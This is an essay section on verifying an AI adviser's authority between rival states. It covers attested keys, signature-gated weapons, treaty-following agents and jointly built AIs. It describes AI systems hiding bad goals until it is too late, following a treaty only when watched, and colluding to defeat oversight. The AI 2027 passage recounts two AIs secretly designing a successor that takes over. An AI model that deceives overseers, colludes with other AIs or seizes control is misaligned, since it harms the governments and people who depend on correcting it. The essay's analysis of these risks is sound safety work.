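### M sees only part of the picture

A can control M's advice almost as well by leaving out facts as by giving it false briefings. For example, A could show M that B has moved three divisions to the border, but omit B's notice, sent a month earlier, that they were coming for an exercise. A can also choose which question to ask. M may oppose a strike, but if A asks only which of three targets could be hit with the fewest civilian deaths, M may well pick one, and A can then truthfully report that M chose the target.

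Governments have misled their own leaders in this way. In August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a North Vietnamese attack that never happened, and President Johnson ordered air strikes. In a study made public in 2005, Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, concluded that the agency had given Johnson's officials only the intercepted messages that supported the report. An AI adviser that relied on the same messages would have been just as wrong about the attack, even if its goals were peaceful.

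B is well placed to check whether M has been told about B's own actions, because B knows what they were. It could keep hashes of the official notices it sends to A, and have the trusted computers in the sealed room report whether each notice reached M before M gave its advice. That would expose the missing notice about the exercise without showing B the rest of the briefing. It wouldn't reveal what A had learned from its spies and kept from M. A treaty could also let M request documents and require A to log every refusal, so that a long run of refusals just before a crisis would itself be a warning.

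### Ministers overrule M when it matters

M may have full information and a say in every decision, and A may still overrule it on the ones B cares about. Suppose A reports that it followed M on 980 of 1,000 decisions last year, but its ministers would have made the same choice without M in 960 of those cases. M and the ministers then disagreed on only 40 decisions, and the ministers followed M on 20 of them. If the other 20 include every decision about the use of force, M's goals had no effect where B most needed them to.

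To measure M's influence, B has to know what the ministers would have done without it. Each minister could write down their own choice before reading M's answer. A could give B a hash of these notes, then reveal the notes a year later so B can check them against it. If the ministers often chose "blockade", M's answer was "wait", and A waited, M changed the outcome. The ministers could cheat by writing down choices they never meant, to make M look influential. This would be harder to keep up if they also had to defend those choices to colleagues who didn't know about the deception.

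### If humans must stay in charge

A may have promised to overrule M. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the year of talks before that agreement as "grinding diplomacy". AsiaOne reported that the Shenzhen agreement is broader and covers all major military operations. The US also has similar rules for itself. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum from June calls for national security AI to be steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability.

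Under rules like these, a minister who ignores M's advice may just be doing the job properly, and B can't treat that as evidence of cheating. The effect on B's forecast is easy to calculate. Suppose M almost never recommends striking first. Let *q* be the chance that A's leaders want to strike in a given crisis, and *r* the chance that they go ahead over M's objection. Then

chance of a strike ≈ *q* × *r*.

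If *q* is 20 percent and the leaders always overrule M, the chance of a strike is 20 percent, the same as if M didn't exist. If M talks them out of it half the time, the chance is 10 percent. B learns nothing about *q* or *r* from inspecting M's goals, because both depend on the leaders.

Binding A's leaders to whatever M decides, to try to force *r* to zero, would be dangerous for both countries. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that this was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. M could make a similar mistake, act on a false briefing, or change character after a bad update that both sides had approved. Even B would then want someone in A to be able to stop M. A's citizens would also lose the power to remove whoever had decided on a war.

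The better reply is that B can learn something from inspecting M even if M has only part of the power. Leaders who overrule M have to do it knowingly, in front of staff who have read its advice and might disclose that it was overruled. M also shapes the options that leaders see. In some jobs, such as stopping an intrusion into a computer network, a minister may have no time to intervene, so M's goals largely determine whether the response damages B's hospitals.

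An override can be a useful warning that A's leaders are aggressive. Suppose, using invented figures, that B thinks there is a 10 percent chance of this. B expects aggressive leaders to overrule M's restraint in half of all crises, and cautious ones in 2 percent. If B learns of one such override, its estimate rises to about 74 percent. If a crisis passes without one, the estimate falls to about 5 percent. This assumes that B would hear of an override, which A's leaders would try hard to prevent.

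The conflict with human control is also limited. As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen agreement forbids launching a major operation without a human, but it doesn't require that humans be able to override M's veto. A could therefore keep the agreement and still require approval from both a human and M before any attack. Petrov's kind of override would remain possible, because a human could always refuse to fire. Whether keys and signed orders could make M's veto binding is a separate problem. A's generals would also fear that M might wrongly block retaliation for a real attack. They might accept a veto that applied only to first strikes, but then A would have to decide during a crisis who had struck first.

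## Can authority be tied to the inspected model?

B can rely more on A's promise never to attack without M's approval if A's forces cannot attack without it. Engineers can already arrange something like this on a small scale. M could hold the only key to something A needs, such as a bank account, or A's weapons could reject any order that lacks M's signature. If A accepts neither, B can still compare M's decisions with A's later actions.

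### Keys that nobody else holds

Whoever has the password to an account controls it, so an AI system with the only copy has some real power. It is hard to prove, though, that no person kept another copy. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot that appeared in June 2024, as independently managing its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet. But Nous Research, in *setting your pet rock free*, pointed out that a person had to copy the chatbot's words and post them. Followers couldn't tell whether that person had changed some of the posts or written a few.

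The AI company Nous Research and Flashbots, which researches cryptocurrency, tried to remove this doubt with an agent called TEE_HEE. It went live on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. The agent's program ran in a TEE and took over an X account in four steps.

1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it had generated inside the TEE.
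2. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email account it now controlled.
3. It deleted any phone number and connected apps and ended every open session, since each of these could have let the developers back in.
4. The chip signed an attestation report containing the account's name. The program could obtain this report only after taking over the account, and anyone could compare it with the published source code.

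The wallet was simpler. The program generated the key inside the TEE, so there was no earlier copy to worry about.

The developers set the program to release the X account's password to them after seven days so that they could get back in. They could also shut down the machine at any time. B would be more concerned that the language model ran outside the TEE. The program got its text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various models, and the developers trusted OpenRouter to use the right one. The attestation report therefore showed which program held the password but not which model wrote the posts. A would have to put M's weights inside the TEE as well.

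X could also have suspended the account or given it to someone else, because a password works only while X's servers accept it. A's central bank would have the same power over any account in M's name. A stolen key is harder to notice, because an order signed with a copy of M's key would look exactly like an order from M. TEE_HEE relied on Intel's TEE technology, and a year later TEE.fail showed that secret keys could be extracted from Intel's processors.

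A could start by giving M much less power. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services that keep a key in a TEE and sign only payments that meet fixed rules, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted recipients. A might let M release up to $50 million a month in food aid and nothing else. B would learn little about war, but both sides could find out whether the arrangement works.

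### Weapons that check for a signature

Suppose A gives M a veto over launches from a missile base. A launch could then work like this:

1. An officer requests a launch, and the request gets a number that no other request will have.
2. If M approves, its TEE signs a message with that number, the missile, the target and a time limit.
3. The officer signs the same message.
4. The launcher checks both signatures, the number and the time limit, and refuses to arm the missile if anything is wrong.

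*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents in business. In its example, an agent needs signed proofs from three separate systems before it can release new software. The proofs confirm that the software has passed its tests, a code review and a security scan. Each proof applies to one request, so the agent can't reuse an old one.

The launcher also needs evidence that M, and not some other model, made the decision. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026), a security chip signs the model's measurement together with a fresh random number and a hash of the outcome. In a small test, the checking program accepted a genuine record, flagged a swapped model and a replayed report, and rejected a record with a forged outcome. But the test used a software imitation of the chip and a made-up value in place of the model's hash. *Agent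 Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that blocks any agent whose model, tools or system prompt differ from the approved versions. It has run only in a simulation, without signed reports from hardware.

The closest military equivalent is the *permissive action link*, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy signed a memorandum on such locks for nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962, according to a mailing-list exchange that includes Karn (1997). Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, writes that the locks are meant to stop enemies, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. Concern about allies was the original reason for the locks. Some newer locks ruin the warhead if someone tampers with them.

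An ally with an American warhead on its territory had the weapon but could not use it without someone else's consent, which is roughly the position B wants A to be in. However, the United States had designed the warhead, fitted the lock and kept the codes. A designs its own missiles, so it could build some without locks or have its engineers replace the locks on the rest.

That would at least take time. If A had 400 missiles and ten teams that each needed two days to refit one, the work would take 80 days. B's inspectors or satellites might notice the work, so the locks could give B some warning even if they couldn't stop A permanently.

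### Looking inside the weapon

B would also need to know that the launcher can't receive orders by another route. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how inspectors could check this without seeing all of a weapon's software. Mittelsteadt wanted to verify that AI can't control a function that a treaty reserves for people, which is the reverse of B's aim, but in both cases the inspectors have to trace where the weapon's orders come from.

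A military drone has separate subsystems, such as navigation, fuel and firing. Under Mittelsteadt's proposal, the owner opens only the relevant ones to inspectors as *verification zones*. The others stay closed as *quarantine zones*, and inspectors assume these may contain AI. A *checkpoint*, a fairly short program that inspectors can read, controls which instructions enter an open zone. It might let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the firing system but block any command to fire from that AI. If the firing system can take a command to fire from a closed zone, the inspectors can't confirm that a human controls it.

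B could use the same design with a different rule. The checkpoint would pass on a command to fire only if both M and an officer had signed it, and any other route into the firing system would be a violation.

Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips in the firing system, which would reveal less of the weapon's design than reading its code. This is only a rough first check, because ordinary processors can also run AI, and a small drone may not need anything faster.

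A hash of the open zones' code would show whether anyone had changed it after the inspection. Inspectors could also attach a sensor that learns the normal pattern of electromagnetic radiation from the drone's electronics and reports any deviation. Researchers funded by the US military detected malicious software this way more than 99 percent of the time, but Mittelsteadt describes the sensor for weapons inspections as theoretical. Existing weapons may be too interconnected to divide into zones, so states would probably have to introduce the design gradually in new weapons.

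None of this covers drones that A never submits for inspection, and Mittelsteadt offers no way to find them. Mittelsteadt accepts that a determined state with enough resources could deceive inspectors. The goal is to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond, and to leave cheaters unsure whether they will be caught. The inspection also can't show who advised the person giving an order, so an officer who reads out instructions from a second AI would still count as a human source.

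### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building AI agents that loyally carry out a state's orders but refuse any action that would breach a particular treaty. M wouldn't have to govern anything. If A came to depend on such agents for logistics, intelligence and cyber operations, its ministers would struggle to carry out a forbidden plan without them.

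Before acting, an agent would look for parts of the treaty that the order might breach and work out what they mean. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk was higher than the treaty allowed. For example, an agent ordered to shut down B's power grid might refuse and suggest strengthening A's grid instead.

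A could try to get round a refusal by giving the order to another department's agents. The article raises this possibility and discusses whether the rule should cover all of a state's agents, or even every agent on its territory, but it analyses only a narrower group. For agents in hidden data centres, or agents that private companies run for the state, it suggests location tracking, electricity records, espionage and better methods of tracing an agent's actions to a state. A treaty could also make each state responsible for every agent operating from its territory, or require it to use treaty-following agents to police the others. These are suggestions for further work, and the article does not settle whether they would prevent evasion on a large scale.

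The declared agents might not be reliable either. Some might follow the treaty only when they noticed someone watching. Agents working together could each judge their own part of an operation legal, even though the whole was not. States would also probably want agents that favoured their own side when the treaty was ambiguous. According to the article, today's agents are still too brittle and unreliable for the scheme.

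### A thousand matches

If A won't give M any keys, B can compare M's decisions with A's conduct. B would rerun M on the declared briefing in the sealed room to confirm its decision, then check whether A had acted on it. This would work only if M's decisions were specific. If M decided only that A should "show restraint", B would have to count almost anything short of war as a match.

Suppose M makes 20,000 decisions in a year. B checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that A did what M decided every time. By the 3/*n* rule, B can be 95 percent confident that A departed from M's decisions at most about

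3/1,000 = 0.3 percent

of the time. That still allows 60 departures. If a dozen of the year's decisions concerned war, they would make up only 0.06 percent of the total, so A could have ignored M on all twelve. B's random sample would have a 54 percent chance of including none of them.

B should therefore check all twelve, even though so few matches can't prove much. To rely on them, B must also assume that A will keep behaving as it has so far, but a government planning one surprise attack has a strong reason to follow M until that day.

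B also needs a record of A's actions that A can't rewrite. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an AI agent's request sign a receipt for it. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a log that nobody can secretly edit. A and B could adapt this so that B could read the receipts too. If M decided to send grain to a third country, the foreign port could sign a receipt for the shipment, and A could not later change the recorded amount.

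Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipt if it bypasses the participating services, and that services can collude with the agent's operator. Collusion would be a serious problem inside A, where the ministries and the army all answer to the same government. Receipts are therefore most useful for actions that involve foreign banks, ports or embassies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) notes that signed actions have a similar limit, since harm done outside the signed system has to be traced by ordinary evidence.

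### Power that needs no key

Most of a state's power doesn't depend on a digital signature. A's soldiers obey their officers, its tax collectors follow the law, and its older artillery has no computer that could block an order. Even where M holds a key, A can often use something that doesn't require it.

| What A wants to use | What M could control | What A could do without M |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The only key to an account | Open another account or order the bank to pay |
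| Nuclear missiles | One of the two signatures needed to arm them | Replace the locks or build missiles without them |
| Cyberattacks | Approval of each operation on declared computers | Attack from undeclared computers |
| Troops and warships | Approval of orders sent through official networks | Give the orders by radio or in person |
| Trade restrictions | Approval of changes to the customs system | Tell border guards to turn lorries back |

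M's keys are most useful to B where A would need a long time to build a substitute. A could open a new bank account in an afternoon, but refitting a missile force might take months. For troops, requiring M's signature is little more than a rule that officers have agreed to follow. The rule could still matter if soldiers took it seriously, because they would know from an order without M's approval that their government was breaking its word.

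### If the inspection was wrong

Preventing A from taking back M's authority also creates a risk for B. If B's inspectors have misjudged M's goals, both countries would depend on a dangerous system that neither could remove. Suppose each inspection has a 5 percent chance of passing a model with bad goals. If A replaces M every six months to keep up with other countries, it will need 20 inspections in ten years. If the errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one model with bad goals will be given authority. Inspectors could also pass one bad model after another because of the same blind spot, in which case the errors would not be independent.

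*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes AI agents that could pay for their own operation and keep running after their human operator loses interest or disappears, and calls them a near-term possibility. For any agent with access to money, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends establishing who can pause it, revoke its authority or correct what it has done. *Treaty-Following AI* expresses the hope that treaty-following agents could make some promises between states "nearly irrevocable", but also says that a state should be able to stop its agents at a moment's notice.

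M would be less dangerous with a veto than with command, because a bad model with a veto could block an order but could not start a war by itself. Blocking an order can still be disastrous. If B destroyed the data centre that ran M, A might be unable to retaliate, so B would have a strong reason to attack the data centre first. A would therefore want its officers to be able to fire without M if they lost contact with it, but A could then escape the veto by cutting M's cable.

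A and B also have to decide who can take M's keys away. If A can do so instantly, the keys hardly restrain A. If B has to agree, B could refuse to remove a model whose flaws worked in its favour. A compromise would let A switch M off at once but make A wait 30 days before using the missiles without M's signature. A could then stop a model that was behaving dangerously, and B would have a month's warning. TEE_HEE's seven-day password release was a simple version of such a delay.

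But A could not use the missiles behind those locks during that month. Its generals would probably refuse to include the weapons they rely on to deter an attack. They might accept the delay for weapons A could do without for a month, such as some of its offensive cyber tools, but those tools are among the easiest weapons to copy onto a computer that B has never seen.

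## Would it be easier to build a new system together?

Much of B's difficulty arises because M is A's model. A trained M before any inspector arrived, owns the building where M runs, and could have kept an altered copy. A and B could instead build a new system, N, with engineers from both countries watching every step, and give N the authority they had meant for M. This idea predates today's AI models and began as a proposal about how AIs might make deals with each other.

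### Trade or merge

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list on future AI, Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each will hide some of what it knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on *agency costs*, the expense of getting managers and staff to pursue the company's aims instead of their own. Dai thought merging would suit AIs better, because a merged AI would have no agency costs.

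The two AIs would create a third, which would pursue a weighted average of their goals, and transfer all their information and assets to it. Let U_A(x) be a number for how much A's AI wants an outcome x, and U_B(x) the same for B's. The new AI then tries to maximise

U_N(x) = *w* × U_A(x) + (1 − *w*) × U_B(x).

Suppose sole control of a disputed strait is worth 10 to the side that gets it and 0 to the other, while sharing it is worth 7 to each. With equal weights, sole control scores 5 and sharing scores 7, so N makes them share. If A's weight *w* is above 0.7, N gives the strait to A. A could also win the strait at equal weights by reporting all its numbers three times too large, because its sole control would then score 15 and sharing 14.

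Each AI would only have to check that the new one had the agreed goal when they built it. This seemed much easier to Dai than proving what program an existing AI is running.

Tim Freeman suggested a way to do that harder task. To prove what program it runs, an AI agrees to be replaced. Both sides watch the construction of a new machine that runs the declared program, and the old AI then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down. In an online discussion in 2009, Dai pointed out that two AIs could merge by the same process if the second one also handed over its resources and shut down, and called the technique *secure joint construction*. It needs no court or trusted third party, so it would suit two great powers with no authority above them.

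By then Dai had moved away from the weighted average, because a fixed formula might leave one side worse off than if it had stayed out. Participants in the discussion worked out that the joint machine, N, could enforce any deal that gave each side at least what it could secure alone. If A and B can each secure 3 alone, N can enforce a deal worth 7 to each, or one worth 9 to A and 4 to B. A and B would still have to bargain over which deal to build into N.

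### What each step would settle

For A and B, the procedure has four steps, and each of them bears on different parts of B's original problem.

| Step | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a design | What N's files, software and instructions should be | Whether the design produces the goals they want |
| Build N under joint watch | That N's weights and software are the agreed ones | Whether either side alters N later |
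| Transfer assets to N | That N controls those assets | Anything that A or B keeps back |
| Shut down the original AIs | That M and B's own model no longer compete with N | Hidden copies and undeclared systems |

Joint construction helps most with the first two of B's five claims, that the inspected weights are the ones running and that the software around them is as declared. If both countries guard the building from the day the foundations are laid, neither can secretly take a server to a laboratory and extract its keys. They would still need an update channel that requires two signatures to control later changes to N.

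Unlike Dai's AIs, governments can't shut down after the transfer, so A's ministers, generals and tax collectors would remain. One participant in the 2009 discussion objected that each side would have to trust the promises of everyone who owed allegiance to the other. If A gave N formal command of its navy, for example, B still wouldn't know whether the captains would obey N.

### Holding something back

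Even if a merger benefits both sides, each may do better by keeping some of its assets. Suppose A and B have 100 units each, and N turns every unit it receives into 1.5 and splits the total equally. If both transfer everything, each ends up with 150. If A secretly keeps 20, N produces 270 and gives each side 135, but A has 155 including the 20 it kept. If both keep 20, each ends up with only 140.

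Dai replied that A and B could program N to pursue the joint goals only if both transfer their assets. If only A does, N does exactly what A would have done with those assets, and likewise if only B does. The side that transfers first then loses nothing. Governments are hard to imitate in software, so N could return their assets instead.

This works if N can see what each side has kept. If A hides 20 units and declares that it owned only 80, N will conclude that A has transferred everything. The condition then deters A only to the extent that N or B might find the reserve. If discovery cancels the deal and leaves A with its original 100, A does worse by hiding 20 in the example once the chance of discovery is above about 9 percent. But if the reserve consists of weapons that would let A seize the whole 290 after B had disarmed, the chance has to be above 74 percent to deter A. Epoch AI's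 rough median estimate of the share of chip smuggling that is discovered was 25 percent.

Another participant suggested that the two sides transfer their assets visibly and gradually. If each hands over 1 percent at a time and waits for the other to do the same, neither can lose much if the other openly refuses to continue. A critic of Dai's proposal replied that any loss would still reward treachery, and that a method that prevented the loss would also work for transferring everything at once. Some assets also can't be divided, such as a state's rights and duties under an alliance.

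A hidden reserve also becomes more dangerous as a gradual transfer proceeds. A's secret 20 units are small compared with B's 100 at the start, but they are twice what B has left after handing over 90. By then N would hold most of both countries' assets and might be able to protect B, but only if those assets included weapons and N's orders to use them were obeyed.

Information is the hardest asset to transfer, because the giver still has it. If A moves gold or a missile into N's custody, B can see that A no longer has it. If A gives N the weights of M, A may still have a copy on disk, and its engineers still have their knowledge of how to train another model. Dai's proposal requires each side to transfer all its information, but neither side can verify that the other has kept none. A would need hidden chips to run a secret copy of M, and creating N does not make those chips easier to find.

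### When nobody can read the goals

Dai's AIs had programs that others could check for the agreed goal. If N were an ordinary program, the formula above might be a few lines of its code, and engineers from both countries could read them. A trained neural network has no such lines, so the engineers would choose the training data and the program, and the goals would have to come from training.

Both sides would still learn a good deal from a watched training run. They could use reruns of the kind Cankaya proposes to confirm that the agreed program and data had produced N's weights. They could also stop either side from hiding a backdoor in the random numbers that training uses. A and B would each choose a secret number, exchange hashes of the numbers, and then reveal the numbers and add them. The training program could use the sum as its seed, and neither side could control the sum as long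 as the other chose its number at random.

But both governments could watch every step and still not know what goals N had learned. If A and B each wrote half of the training examples, N wouldn't necessarily learn an even mixture of their goals. It might learn to give whoever was asking the answer they wanted, or pick up something neither side intended, as GPT-4o did when researchers trained it on insecure code. Each side would also have to worry that the other's half contained poisoned examples or traits no reader could see.

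Averaging the weights of M and B's own model wouldn't help. The two models probably have different designs, and even if their weight files matched in shape, averaging the weights wouldn't average the goals. In a 2019 discussion, Dai suggested that AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals and train a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. This assumes that such parts exist and can be found, which nobody has shown for a model like M.

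B therefore needs to inspect N's goals as thoroughly as it inspected M's, and A now needs to do the same. Building N together gives both of them better evidence about its history, which could help the inspectors. But a mistake would also be more dangerous. If both misjudge N after handing everything over, neither has anything left to resist it with, whereas B would still have its own model and forces if it misjudged M.

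Starting with a narrow job would be more sensible. A and B could jointly train a model to screen records in the sealed room and report whether a briefing breaks an agreed rule. They wouldn't have to transfer any weapons to it or shut anything down, and they could compare its reports with those of their own models.

### From Consensus-1 to Plan A

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, shows how the full procedure could fail. In one of its two endings, the United States and China have both handed much of their military planning to superhuman AIs by 2029. The AIs propose that a single successor, Consensus-1, replace them to end the arms race between the two countries. Its goal is supposed to be for both countries to flourish.

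In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together. Under international monitoring, America replaces the old AI on all its chips with the new one, and China does much the same. But both old AIs had secretly acquired their own goals, and their compromise serves them rather than the people who thought they were supervising it. The scenario calls the deal "a sham". Consensus-1 has no rival and takes over in 2030.

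This fictional scenario illustrates a gap in the 2008 proposal as applied to states, though it isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is. The two AIs do roughly what Dai described, and the merger works well for them. International monitors can confirm that Consensus-1 is on every chip, but the governments let the AIs design it and can't tell what it will do.

The same group now recommends that the two countries start with their own AIs instead of a jointly built one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, sets out this "Plan A", which the group describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten, existing companies in both countries would keep training their own models, but in data centres that the other country can audit. The two governments would raise a common ceiling on the models' abilities at the same time. AIs from other companies and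 countries would monitor what each model does.

The plan's checks are meant to ensure that monitored chips run only approved models. Engineers would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips and limit the traffic on the slower one. For example, sending one full update for a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. Inspectors would also tap the remaining traffic, rerun samples of the work, and periodically wipe the racks' memory. Wiping one rack took about 24 hours in an early test by Amodo, though keeping disks out of the racks might reduce this to 43 minutes.

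According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology should take one or two years to get ready. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the first hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and the added cost for each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent.

Plan A gets some of the benefit of joint construction by having companies publish their models' architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. B could then follow M's training from the beginning without helping to build M. The plan also tries to make the agreement reversible. If it collapsed, each side could destroy the other's newer computing power, either through kill switches or because the data centres were in third countries. In the interview's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada.

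The two governments would hand over power only when they were very certain that the AIs' goals were sound, which the group guesses might be around 2040. AIs would then have the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, while people continued to make ordinary policy. Kokotajlo would wait because a capable AI with bad goals may realise that it has them and hide them until it is too late. The group puts the chance that governments adopt something like the plan at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if they do.

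Openness could also help each country run powerful AIs in secret. One critic of the plan wanted Chinese officials and researchers in American AI laboratories at all times, and Americans in Chinese ones, with strict limits on what anyone could publish. Another commenter replied that if someone then found a way to build a superhuman AI with very little compute, both governments would know the method and could each run many such AIs in secret. Building N together would create the same risk, since each country would learn the full method for building it.

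### Who gains if merging is cheap

If AIs could merge easily, the effects would extend well beyond A and B. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, another of Dai's essays, argues that AIs able to combine their goals would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people couldn't count on sharing the protection of those laws. It adds that a *corrigible* AI, which people can shut down or change, seemingly couldn't merge with one that was not corrigible or that answered to different people. A and B would face this problem when deciding who could switch N off.

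*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) makes a related argument that doesn't require AIs to have explicit goals to average. Companies stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of employees. Staff hide information, compete for promotion and need supervision. If all the workers were copies of one AI, loyal to one person, most of these costs would disappear. A country might then put its whole economy under a single AI and outcompete countries that refused to.

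The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that loyal workers still have to understand the plan, and that in Shah's experience of large companies, its size and complexity were the main difficulty. Shah also pointed out that the law already stops many companies from merging, and doubted that countries compete in the way the argument requires, because a less efficient country doesn't vanish as a bankrupt company does.

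Dai replied that the parts of a giant company could run almost independently and still set efficient prices for each other. Less efficient countries would survive, but with a shrinking share of the world's resources and influence. Many people in the West had favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake the West's. Military rivalry would add to the pressure to centralise. Dai admitted that the Soviet example was also a reason to be wary of predicting the future from theory. Shah came to accept that conflicting interests are a bigger problem for companies than poor communication, and that military competition would push countries towards centralisation. They didn't settle how strong the pressure would be in peacetime.

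Others doubted that merging would be easy. An AI that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break a promise more easily than a person with one body can. Today's models can't merge in Dai's sense, and the ability might develop only gradually.

If Dai is right, A has a reason besides reassuring B to give M more authority. A state run largely by copies of M would make it more believable that M decides, but it would also have fewer people who could tell B about a second system. A commenter on Dai's essay noted Nick Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* that an AI project has no unhappy employees whom a rival could bribe to become informants.
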